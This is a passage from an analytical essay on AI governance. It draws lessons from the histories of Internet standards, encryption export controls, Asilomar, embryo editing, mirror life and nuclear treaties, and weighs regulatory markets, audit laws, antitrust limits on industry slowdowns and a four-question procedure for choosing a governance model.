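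Private control also had disadvantages for the government. Vermeer recounts that the IETF refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications, saying the change would weaken security and privacy and burden developers. In 2000 the IETF adopted a general policy of not considering wiretapping requirements when it writes standards. But the refusal covered only the standards. Congress had already required telephone companies to make their equipment tappable, and in 2005 regulators extended the duty to broadband providers. The government could therefore still give orders to companies with cables and offices in the United States, even though it had lost its influence over the design.

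### Losing control of encryption

Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Then banks and other businesses began sending sensitive data between computers, and academics with NSF funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. Within a few years, government was no longer the only expert or serious user.

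The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to persuade NSF to stop funding the research. According to Vermeer, it then warned a professional body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules. The press reported this as harassment, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began to discuss its concerns in public, working with NSF and the American Council on Education. Academics came to accept that some national security review was legitimate, and the agency accepted limits on it. In 1981 a panel of the council recommended that researchers voluntarily submit papers for review before publishing them.

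That agreement covered research, and the next dispute was over products. The government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. For much of the 1990s they could not freely sell mass-market software abroad if its keys were longer than 40 bits. The time needed to try every key of n bits at a rate of r keys per second is

T = 2ⁿ / r

Each extra bit therefore doubles the work. The table assumes a billion keys per second.

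| Key length | Typical use in the 1990s | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported web browsers | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | The US federal standard | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | Browsers sold in the United States | about 10²² years |

In 1995, even with the slower computers of the time, a French researcher named Damien Doligez used borrowed machines to break the encryption on a message from an exported Netscape browser in eight days. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy from other suppliers.

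The government proposed key escrow as a compromise, under which someone keeps a spare key for the authorities. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could collect both halves. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, few people bought phones with the chip, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the escrow feature while keeping the encryption. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

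That year the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Companies had a great deal to lose by then, and Vermeer attributes the breakdown of the earlier consensus partly to their belief that officials had shut them out of decisions. The courts also ruled against the controls. The government had told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an arms-export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

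Designers had built an "export-grade" option with weak ciphers into the standards for secure web traffic, and many servers still accepted it years after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who could intercept a connection could trick both ends into using that option and then break the encryption. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries.

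### Whether the controls bought time

Vermeer judges that the controls "very likely" limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide, although determined users still got it. This is plausible because most people use whatever encryption their software provides, and for years the exported versions used 40-bit keys. That would have helped an intelligence agency interested in careless targets, but careful ones could download PGP, a strong encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released for free in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

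The size of the delay is much harder to establish, because the controls were not the only obstacle. Encryption was slow on the computers of the time, and an American patent covered RSA, the leading public-key method, until September 2000. Everyday use didn't surge after the controls and the patent ended. Encrypted pages didn't make up half of the pages that Firefox users loaded until early 2017, 17 years after decontrol, so export rules were probably not the main thing holding encryption back in the 1990s.

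The controls therefore caused some delay, mostly for people who were not trying hard to hide. They also left everyone with the export-grade flaw, and the National Research Council found some evidence that they led American software companies to lose sales to foreign rivals. A similar restriction on AI might be justified if the feared users are careless amateurs who would use a model as they find it, but not if they are competent and patient.

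The two histories do not prove that governments should always hand a technology over. American officials could be generous with the Internet because they saw no serious danger in it, whereas widespread encryption threatened the NSA's daily work. A planned transfer of encryption would have met the same conflict. Vermeer also connects the Internet's history to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change before anyone knows what needs changing, but hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Government should therefore settle the conditions that matter most while it still has money, a contract or expertise that developers need.

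### AI starts in private hands

For AI, companies already provide most of what government provided for the early Internet. Anthropic's computing bill is close to $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. In 2023 the British government set up the team that became AISI with £100 million, then about $125 million, which would cover that bill for little more than a day. This shows that no government can steer AI development by threatening to withdraw its funding. It doesn't show that AISI is too small, because testing a model costs far less than building one.

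Government is also a minor customer. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if Anthropic had received the full amount in a single year, the money would have covered half of one per cent of the company's present computing bill. A buyer of that size can ask for special terms but can't decide how the main product develops.

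The balance of expertise is less one-sided. Officials know more about weapons and hostile states, as the discussion of liability noted, and AISI, a public body, has recruited people able to test the strongest models. But company spending on compute is growing several-fold a year, while public budgets are not. A reasonable entry for frontier models in December 2026 would be "companies lead on money, users and most expertise, and their lead in money is growing". The entry for AI in weapons guidance or intelligence analysis could well differ, since the state is the main user there.

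When companies lead, government can still command them, buy from them, or leave them to organise themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four such arrangements for protecting AI models from theft and misuse. The researchers studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. Their ratings of the arrangements are judgements rather than measurements.

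| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry consortium certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

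Purchasing rules affect only developers that want government business, and demanding rules may drive some of them away. Companies can similarly leave an industry consortium if they dislike its standards. Mitch and colleagues think catastrophic risk would justify government enforcement, while a milder view of the risk would justify something lighter. But government enforcement requires inspectors who understand the technology, and they are governments' scarcest resource.

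### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a way for government to keep its authority while bringing in outside expertise. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated. They argue that under existing policy, legislators lack the technical knowledge to turn goals such as fairness or safety into tests. They also argue that when legislators leave the details to standards bodies, engineers who mostly work for the affected companies make political choices on the public's behalf.

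Hadfield and Clark add that the standards often leave the details open. One international standard requires a company to have an AI policy with objectives such as fairness, but lets the company decide what fairness means. The standards are also not freely available. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for a set of 14 and were forbidden to share them.

Under their scheme:

1. The government chooses an outcome, either a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
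2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires AI developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Each developer chooses one and may switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines. It may also build its own tools, such as software that automatically samples the developer's data.
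5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails.

Regulators compete on price and convenience, but the licence is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark hope that profit will attract investors and engineers to checking AI, as it has to building it.

The main example is the risk that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date after which every developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. At first nobody would know how to measure success precisely, so a group of experts would judge licence applicants against a general principle. An applicant's testing would have to justify high confidence that the model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would re-examine licence-holders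 often and replace the principle with specific measures as they learned more.

Governments may be less helpless than this proposal assumes. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Chinese officials set those thresholds quickly, but nobody yet knows how they affect the quality of the models, and setting thresholds is easier than justifying them.

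### When the regulated choose and pay the regulator

The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks whose products they rated, gave high ratings to many of the investments that failed in 2008. Hadfield and Clark cite this as a warning, along with the Boeing 737 MAX case, where the aviation authority lacked the money to supervise the safety work it had left to Boeing.

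A small model shows what the threat of losing a licence has to achieve. Suppose that a lenient review keeps a client worth G to the regulator, that its licence is worth L, and that the government detects leniency and revokes the licence with probability p. Honesty pays if

p > G / L

Suppose the regulator's licence is worth $100 million. If it has many small clients worth $1 million each, the government needs to catch only 1 lenient review in 100 to deter leniency. If the regulator has a single frontier developer worth $20 million as a client, the government must catch 1 in 5, which means repeating much of the regulator's work. Capture is therefore a greater danger where the cost of entry is high and clients are few.

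The other main advantage of the scheme also shrinks when there are few developers. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This would greatly reduce its work in overseeing employers that use AI to screen job applicants. But if only six companies build frontier models, the government might have as many regulators to watch as developers. It would still gain expertise, which may be reason enough to use the scheme, but Hadfield and Clark accept that competing regulators would struggle to survive in a market with two or three customers.

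Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some readings taken again. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could assign AI regulators in the same way, but companies would lose the free choice of regulator on which Hadfield and Clark rely for competition.

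Hadfield and Clark also expect the model to work across borders. Several countries could license the same regulator without first agreeing on common rules, so a company might satisfy all of them with one set of checks. This suits matters on which countries legitimately differ, such as fairness in hiring, but is much less suited to biological misuse, because one government that licensed a lax regulator could put everyone else at risk.

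### American laws and the missing auditors

Several American states adopted related ideas in 2026. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organisations in April, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for them. In May, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme in which the state would set safety goals and authorise private bodies to check products against them. Developers whose products passed would get a seal of approval and evidence to use if they were sued. Fathom quotes Hadfield in support. Participation is voluntary, so the products most in need of checking may never enter. In July, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom calls the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification.

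Illinois went further with a law, signed in July, that requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece, explains that the auditor must check whether the company followed its own safety plan. A company with an undemanding plan could therefore pass, which is an important difference from a regulatory market. A developer may not hire an auditor with which it shares a financial interest, but the law creates no licence or professional body for auditors.

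The author doubts that suitable auditors exist. Accounting firms know how to audit but would have to learn about frontier models. Specialist testing groups know the models, but many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The author expects a profession to form, citing Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. This example is encouraging for the long run, but the first Illinois audits are due in little more than a year.

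California has begun to address this gap. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September. One creates a framework for audits, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A registry can exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, but auditors still need reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce such conflicts, but that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to.

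Washington, by contrast, was moving towards an approach that favours self-regulation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives endorsed this approach around the time of the White House accord. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that Trump said the accord's signatories would "self-police".

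### What rivals may agree among themselves

Self-regulation has a legal limit, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. The subscribers claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

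Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding the pace between themselves. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They trace the alleged coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

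The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since public support for a proposal is not a commitment to carry it out. If they can prove one, safety may be a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that a group of competitors can't justify a restraint by saying that competition itself is harmful.

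Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one before starting work. Both positions can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Rivals that adopt the same test for dangerous capabilities, or warn each other about an attack, still compete to build better products. Engineers' agreement on Internet standards made competition easier, because any company could then build compatible equipment. But a joint promise to release models later, or to train smaller ones, directly limits what customers can buy.

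Official encouragement would not remove the legal risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. An industry pact to limit training therefore needs a statute, or at least a formal exemption. Fortune reports that Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation. Without a statute or exemption, a developer that wants to slow down and avoid the risk has to do so alone, even if its competitors do not.

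## Testing whether the parties share interests

An antitrust exemption would let rival AI companies promise each other to slow down, but it would not give them a reason to keep the promise. Whether they have one depends on whether they form what Vermeer calls a community of shared interests, which combines several conditions. Suppose ten boats fish a lake where the catch is falling. The owners may all agree that the stock is in danger but disagree about whether to fish less or leave the spawning grounds alone. Even if they agree to fish less, an owner who will retire next year gains nothing, because the stock will recover too late.

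An assessor should ask whether the parties agree that a risk exists, whether they agree on what to do about it, and whether each of them would be better off if everyone held back than if nobody did. The assessor also has to identify the parties, which may be researchers, companies or states. An agreement among researchers to give up an experiment does not bind their employers or governments, and an army may still want to carry it out.

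### What a party gains by cheating

A party gains from an agreement if joint restraint is worth more to it than an unrestrained race. But it may gain even more by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China in this way. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, yet in the basic model they end up sabotaging each other. Later versions add decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse.

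Repeated dealings can still support an agreement if the others catch a breach early enough. Suppose they discover it after k years and then give up restraint for good, and that the party values each year at a fraction w of the year before. Keeping the agreement pays if

wᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The table assumes that R is 6, P is 2 and w is 0.9.

| Yearly value of cheating (T) | Others must discover it within |
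|---|---|
| 5 | No limit, since cheating is worth less than restraint |
| 8 | About 10 years |
| 20 | About 2 years and 5 months |
| 60 | About 8 months |

Inspectors can therefore offset a moderate temptation, but a very large one leaves them little time. Beliefs about the risk also affect T. Someone who expects an experiment to start an incurable epidemic gains nothing by doing it in secret, but a colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary may see only the prospect of a famous publication.

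### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to join bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because the bacterium that might end up carrying the viral genes lives in the human gut. Better techniques soon made such combinations much easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or to other viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,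 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments that scientists had paused. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Paul Berg settled the guest list. A few lawyers attended, as did 16 journalists, who agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

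Working groups reported on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, and the delegates debated how hazardous each kind of experiment was and what containment it needed. One proposal was to use weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. The delegates kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg (2004), in an essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, defends this choice, arguing that those possibilities were still far off, while researchers were already planning the experiments under discussion.

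Even on this agenda, agreement was hard to reach. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that an accident could bring, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning, all but four or five voted for a provisional statement that most work should resume under safeguards. A day later, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

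The participants had something to gain by agreeing. Berg says they had a stake in advancing the science and in not letting others set the rules. They had little to gain by cheating, since the moratorium lasted only about seven months and many of the researchers depended on public grants. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that NIH made its later guidelines a condition of funding and that even companies without NIH money complied voluntarily. Stanford did apply for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but there was hardly an industry yet. Genentech, the first major company to rely on the technique, opened in 1976.

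The rules stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978, when NIH relaxed them. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can coordinate. But because there was probably no disaster to prevent, it is only weak evidence that coordination prevents disasters.

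The agreement also did little to bind anyone else. American towns and Congress argued for years about restricting the research. The Soviet delegates joined the consensus, and their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. A month later the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons, came into force with the Soviet Union as a party. But the convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet government was already building a large secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* finds the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and expert on biological warfare, surprising. Meselson might have broadened the discussion at the conference, but no group of biologists could have bound the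 Soviet army to an agreement.

### Disagreement over human embryos

By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise method of editing genes. Changes to an embryo's genes last for life and pass to any descendants. Scientists soon called for a moratorium on such changes until they could agree on how to make them safely and ethically. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the project and did not stop it. The experiment broke Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

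In 2019 a group of scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on all clinical uses. This time many leading scientists objected. They agreed that the problems needed attention, but thought a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful. Later reports by the World Health Organization (WHO), and by the US National Academies with Britain's Royal Society, did not recommend a moratorium. They proposed other controls, including criteria for allowing clinical trials.

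Vermeer points out that the earlier debate was about laboratory safety, where technical evidence can help people agree, whereas much of the dispute over embryos is ethical. The embryo dispute also involved more people with a stake in the outcome and larger commercial interests. The temptation to cheat was different too, because He Jiankui could hope to be remembered as the first person to create gene-edited babies, and a fertility clinic can earn money from patients without needing a research grant. In 2004 Berg had already predicted that the Asilomar model would work less well for this kind of gene therapy, citing economic self-interest and nearly irreconcilable ethical conflicts.

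### Refraining from mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, often recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 researchers called for nobody to create such organisms. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

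Some of the researchers who warned about mirror bacteria were giving up their own goal. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun working towards a mirror cell around 2018. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some of the people who wrote the report had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to design and build such cells. They could change course without losing much, since mirror bacteria have few known uses. Chemistry World reports that the group concluded manufacturers could make the same unusual molecules by other means. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

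By October 2026 several institutions had responded, but no binding worldwide ban existed. A UNESCO bioethics committee had called for a precautionary moratorium. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but acknowledges that stopping all such work, including privately funded work, will require further legislation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that scientists disagree about where on the path to a mirror bacterium to draw the line. The same techniques produce useful mirror molecules, including a drug for dialysis patients, so drawing the line too early would prevent much useful medical work.

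Accounts differ on how well researchers are refraining from work towards mirror life. Mint's May 2026 opinion piece *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says that a moratorium exists and has held, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who is disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. In a statement published by Think Global Health, scientists said they knew of nobody with the long-term goal of creating mirror life, whereas WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. The accounts may differ partly in whether they count work on components. Researchers' restraint has not yet been severely tested, because nobody is close enough to success to be strongly tempted.

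The temptation to create mirror life could grow as the techniques improve. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, suggest that someone might go ahead if they reject the scientific warnings, think they can contain the organism, or imagine it would make a controllable weapon. Anyone who believed any of these things would see much more to gain from cheating than Adamala and Glass do, and in this case one cheat could be enough to cause the harm.

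### Two attempts to control the bomb

States negotiated over nuclear weapons in 1946 and again in the 1960s, with opposite results. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the first plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It drew on an official American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international authority to run all mining, refining and production of the raw materials for bombs. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first, and the plan never took effect.

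The Soviet Union was one of the main sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which succeeded. Hatz summarises an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) for the change in the Soviet position. In 1946 the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, because the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb while the Soviets gave up the chance to acquire it. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both had an interest in preventing more countries from getting the bomb. In the terms used above, both now preferred joint restraint to an unrestrained spread of weapons.

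A rival explanation is that alliances and pressure did more to keep countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints an account by Rosenthal and Stern (2019). They write that NATO and the American alliance with Japan met the security needs of countries that might otherwise have wanted nuclear weapons, and that the threat of sanctions can deter others. South Korea fits this account well. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and dropped it under American pressure a few years later.

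Mutual vulnerability explains why the two superpowers wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not why most other countries joined. France and China had nuclear weapons and were at least as vulnerable, yet they stayed out until 1992. Alliances and pressure better explain the behaviour of the smaller states, but some country had to want to apply that pressure, so the two explanations are compatible. Someone choosing a governance model therefore need not find one interest that every country shares, because two powerful countries may share an interest in restraint and give the others separate reasons to accept it.

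Another weakness of the comparison is that the 1968 treaty required much less of the superpowers. The Baruch Plan would have put their nuclear industries under an international authority, whereas the treaty let them keep their weapons. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who attribute the Baruch Plan's failure partly to secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Even if the two governments had shared more interests in 1946, they might have rejected such a demanding plan.

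### Signs to look for

The cases suggest four signs that an agreement on restraint could hold:

- **A shared description of the harm.** The assessor can ask each party separately what it fears and how the harm would come about. If the answers differ, the parties will probably want different remedies.
- **Few parties.** The number that matters is how many could break the agreement, which may be far from the number who sign it.
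- **Small gains from defecting.** The assessor should estimate what a party would win by cheating, and how long it could cheat before the others noticed.
- **A trusted convenor.** Somebody has to bring the parties together without being a competitor or appearing to work for one, as the National Academies did for the biologists.

| Case | Shared description of the harm | Few parties | Small gains from defecting | Trusted convenor |
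|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embryo editing, 2019 | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Mirror life, 2026 | Mostly | Yes, for now | Yes, for those who accept the warnings | Partly |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Two main sponsors | Yes, for the superpowers | Partly |

These ratings are judgements made with hindsight. The most instructive row is the Baruch Plan, which failed even though everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and very few countries could build one soon. The United States had written the plan, and the Soviet Union stood to gain a great deal by staying out.

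Any rule the parties agree on should also be simple. AI Safety Fundamentals reprints a passage by Scharre (2018) on why European armies kept to "no gas" in the Second World War but failed to spare civilians from bombing. Each side could easily tell whether the other had used gas, whereas a limit on bombing left room for argument about targets and accidents. Fear of retaliation in kind did most to enforce the ban on gas. Mirror life has a clear final line, the creation of a living mirror organism, but a response may come too late once someone has crossed it.

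### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed its open letter, but development continued. Mint argues that mirror-life researchers succeeded because they agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, their community was small, no commercial capital or national strategy depended on the work, and its pioneers were willing to abandon it. It concludes that AI met none of these conditions.

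This is mostly right, but it overstates the number of parties as an obstacle. The AI community was large, but probably fewer than ten companies could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 within six months, so an agreement among them was conceivable. The problem with the 2023 letter was that the heads of the leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign it. Most of its signatories were asking others to stop, whereas Berg's committee had promised to defer its own experiments.

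The letter did worse on the other signs of shared interests. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, which call for different remedies. A pause that left existing models in use would do little for someone worried about propaganda. The gains from defecting were also large and unequal. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI from extending its lead while its competitors caught up, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to refuse. The Soviet Union had a similar reason in 1946, although it was behind rather than ahead. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he set up a new AI company.

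The Future of Life Institute was a plausible convenor, since it had brought leading AI researchers together at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up a set of principles. But in 2023 it published its demand for a pause without involving the companies in working out the terms. A neutral body might have got the companies to attend a meeting, but it could not have made a pause equally attractive to all of them.

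A more recent appeal corrects some of these faults. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. This danger is more specific, and the signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down. They also asked for preparation before any slowdown, which is a smaller burden on the companies. But the employees cannot commit their companies to slowing down, and neither they nor the companies can commit China.

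### Building a shared interest

Parties can come to share interests that they didn't share at the start. Several of the scientists who warned about mirror life had wanted to create it, and The Straits Times reports that their own analysis changed their minds. For this reason, Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States begin with open scientific collaboration and joint risk assessments, especially with China. They warn that working only with allies could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid. This approach can work where the parties disagree about facts, but it will help less where they agree on the facts and one of them expects to win.

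In that case the parties' gains and losses have to change, which usually takes longer. Twenty-two years separated the Baruch Plan from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then the Soviet Union had its own arsenal. Governments can speed this up by offering benefits, as the treaty did with civilian nuclear energy, or by making cheating easier to detect. Waiting for an equivalent of mutual vulnerability may not work for AI. AI Safety Fundamentals includes Zaidi and Dafoe's observation that additional nuclear weapons have little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

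Vermeer suggests that a serious incident might create the missing consensus on AI. The history of nuclear weapons gives this idea limited support. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the shock of the atomic bomb made radical proposals acceptable for a few years, but support for them was fragile. An incident may persuade governments to negotiate without making the terms worth accepting, so it would help to have a proposal ready that offers each side something.

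Interests can also diverge again, as those of American academics and the National Security Agency did over encryption. An assessor should recheck the signs whenever cheating may have become more valuable, such as after a technical breakthrough or a large investment.

Rivals who can't agree to slow down may still share a narrower interest in avoiding accidents. Hatz describes a study by Ding (2024) of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple safety measures were easier to share, while complex ones required close technical work and great trust because each side risked revealing secrets. AI talks between the United States and China could begin with something simple, such as a way to warn each other of an accident, since neither government would have to show the other its models.

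## Combining the answers into a choice

The answers for the five features may conflict. A technology can be dangerous enough to need a treaty but so cheap that no one could enforce one. Vermeer gives three scenarios but no weights for the features or order in which to consider them, so an assessor whose case falls between the scenarios has to decide which feature matters most.

The procedure below is a reconstruction based on Vermeer's histories, but Vermeer does not propose it and might not accept it. It uses each feature to answer a separate question, so the features don't need weights. A doctor prescribing a drug asks whether the patient needs treatment, whether the drug works and whether the patient will take it, and an urgent need does not make up for a drug that does nothing. Similarly, the breadth of the risk shows whether a technology needs international rules. The cost of entry and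 control of physical assets show whether anyone could enforce them, the leading sector shows who has to take part, and shared interests show whether the parties would keep their promises.

### Four questions in order

1. How broad is the risk? If the victims would mostly be customers, or others who can sue whoever harmed them and collect the money, choose market-based governance backed by ordinary national law. If the harm could reach many strangers but would stay in one country, choose a hybrid with a national regulator. If it could cross borders and one country's lapse would be enough to cause it, the technology needs international rules, so go on to the next question.
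2. Could anyone enforce those rules? Look for a small number of capable actors, and for an asset that outsiders can find, count and withhold. With both, inspection is practical. With only one, plan for a hybrid in which whoever has some power over developers, such as a funder or a supplier, does the enforcing. With neither, don't rely on keeping the technology from people. Look for something else that a wrongdoer would need, and spend money on defences.
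3. Who leads development? Governments that lead it can make promises about their own conduct. If companies lead, a treaty achieves little until each government passes laws that bind them, and it will need their expertise to write those laws.
4. Do the parties share an interest in restraint? If each would do better under joint restraint than in a race, and the others would catch a cheat in time, a treaty can hold. Otherwise, settle for measures that need little trust, such as accident warnings or controls that one country can impose alone, and try to change what the parties stand to gain.

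For the fourth question, Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two situations from game theory. In a coordination problem, everybody wants a common rule and nobody gains by departing from it, as with driving on the same side of the road. Norms and professional bodies can handle that. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, so the agreement needs explicit rewards and penalties. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to compete over advanced AI, which makes it more like a prisoner's dilemma.

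The table applies the four questions to the technologies in Vermeer's study.

| Technology and date | Broad risk? | Enforceable? | Who leads? | Shared interest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Yes | Yes: few states, and material that inspectors can weigh | Governments | Yes, between the superpowers | International |
| Internet, early 1990s | Little that anyone foresaw | Not needed | Companies and engineers, increasingly | Yes | Market-based |
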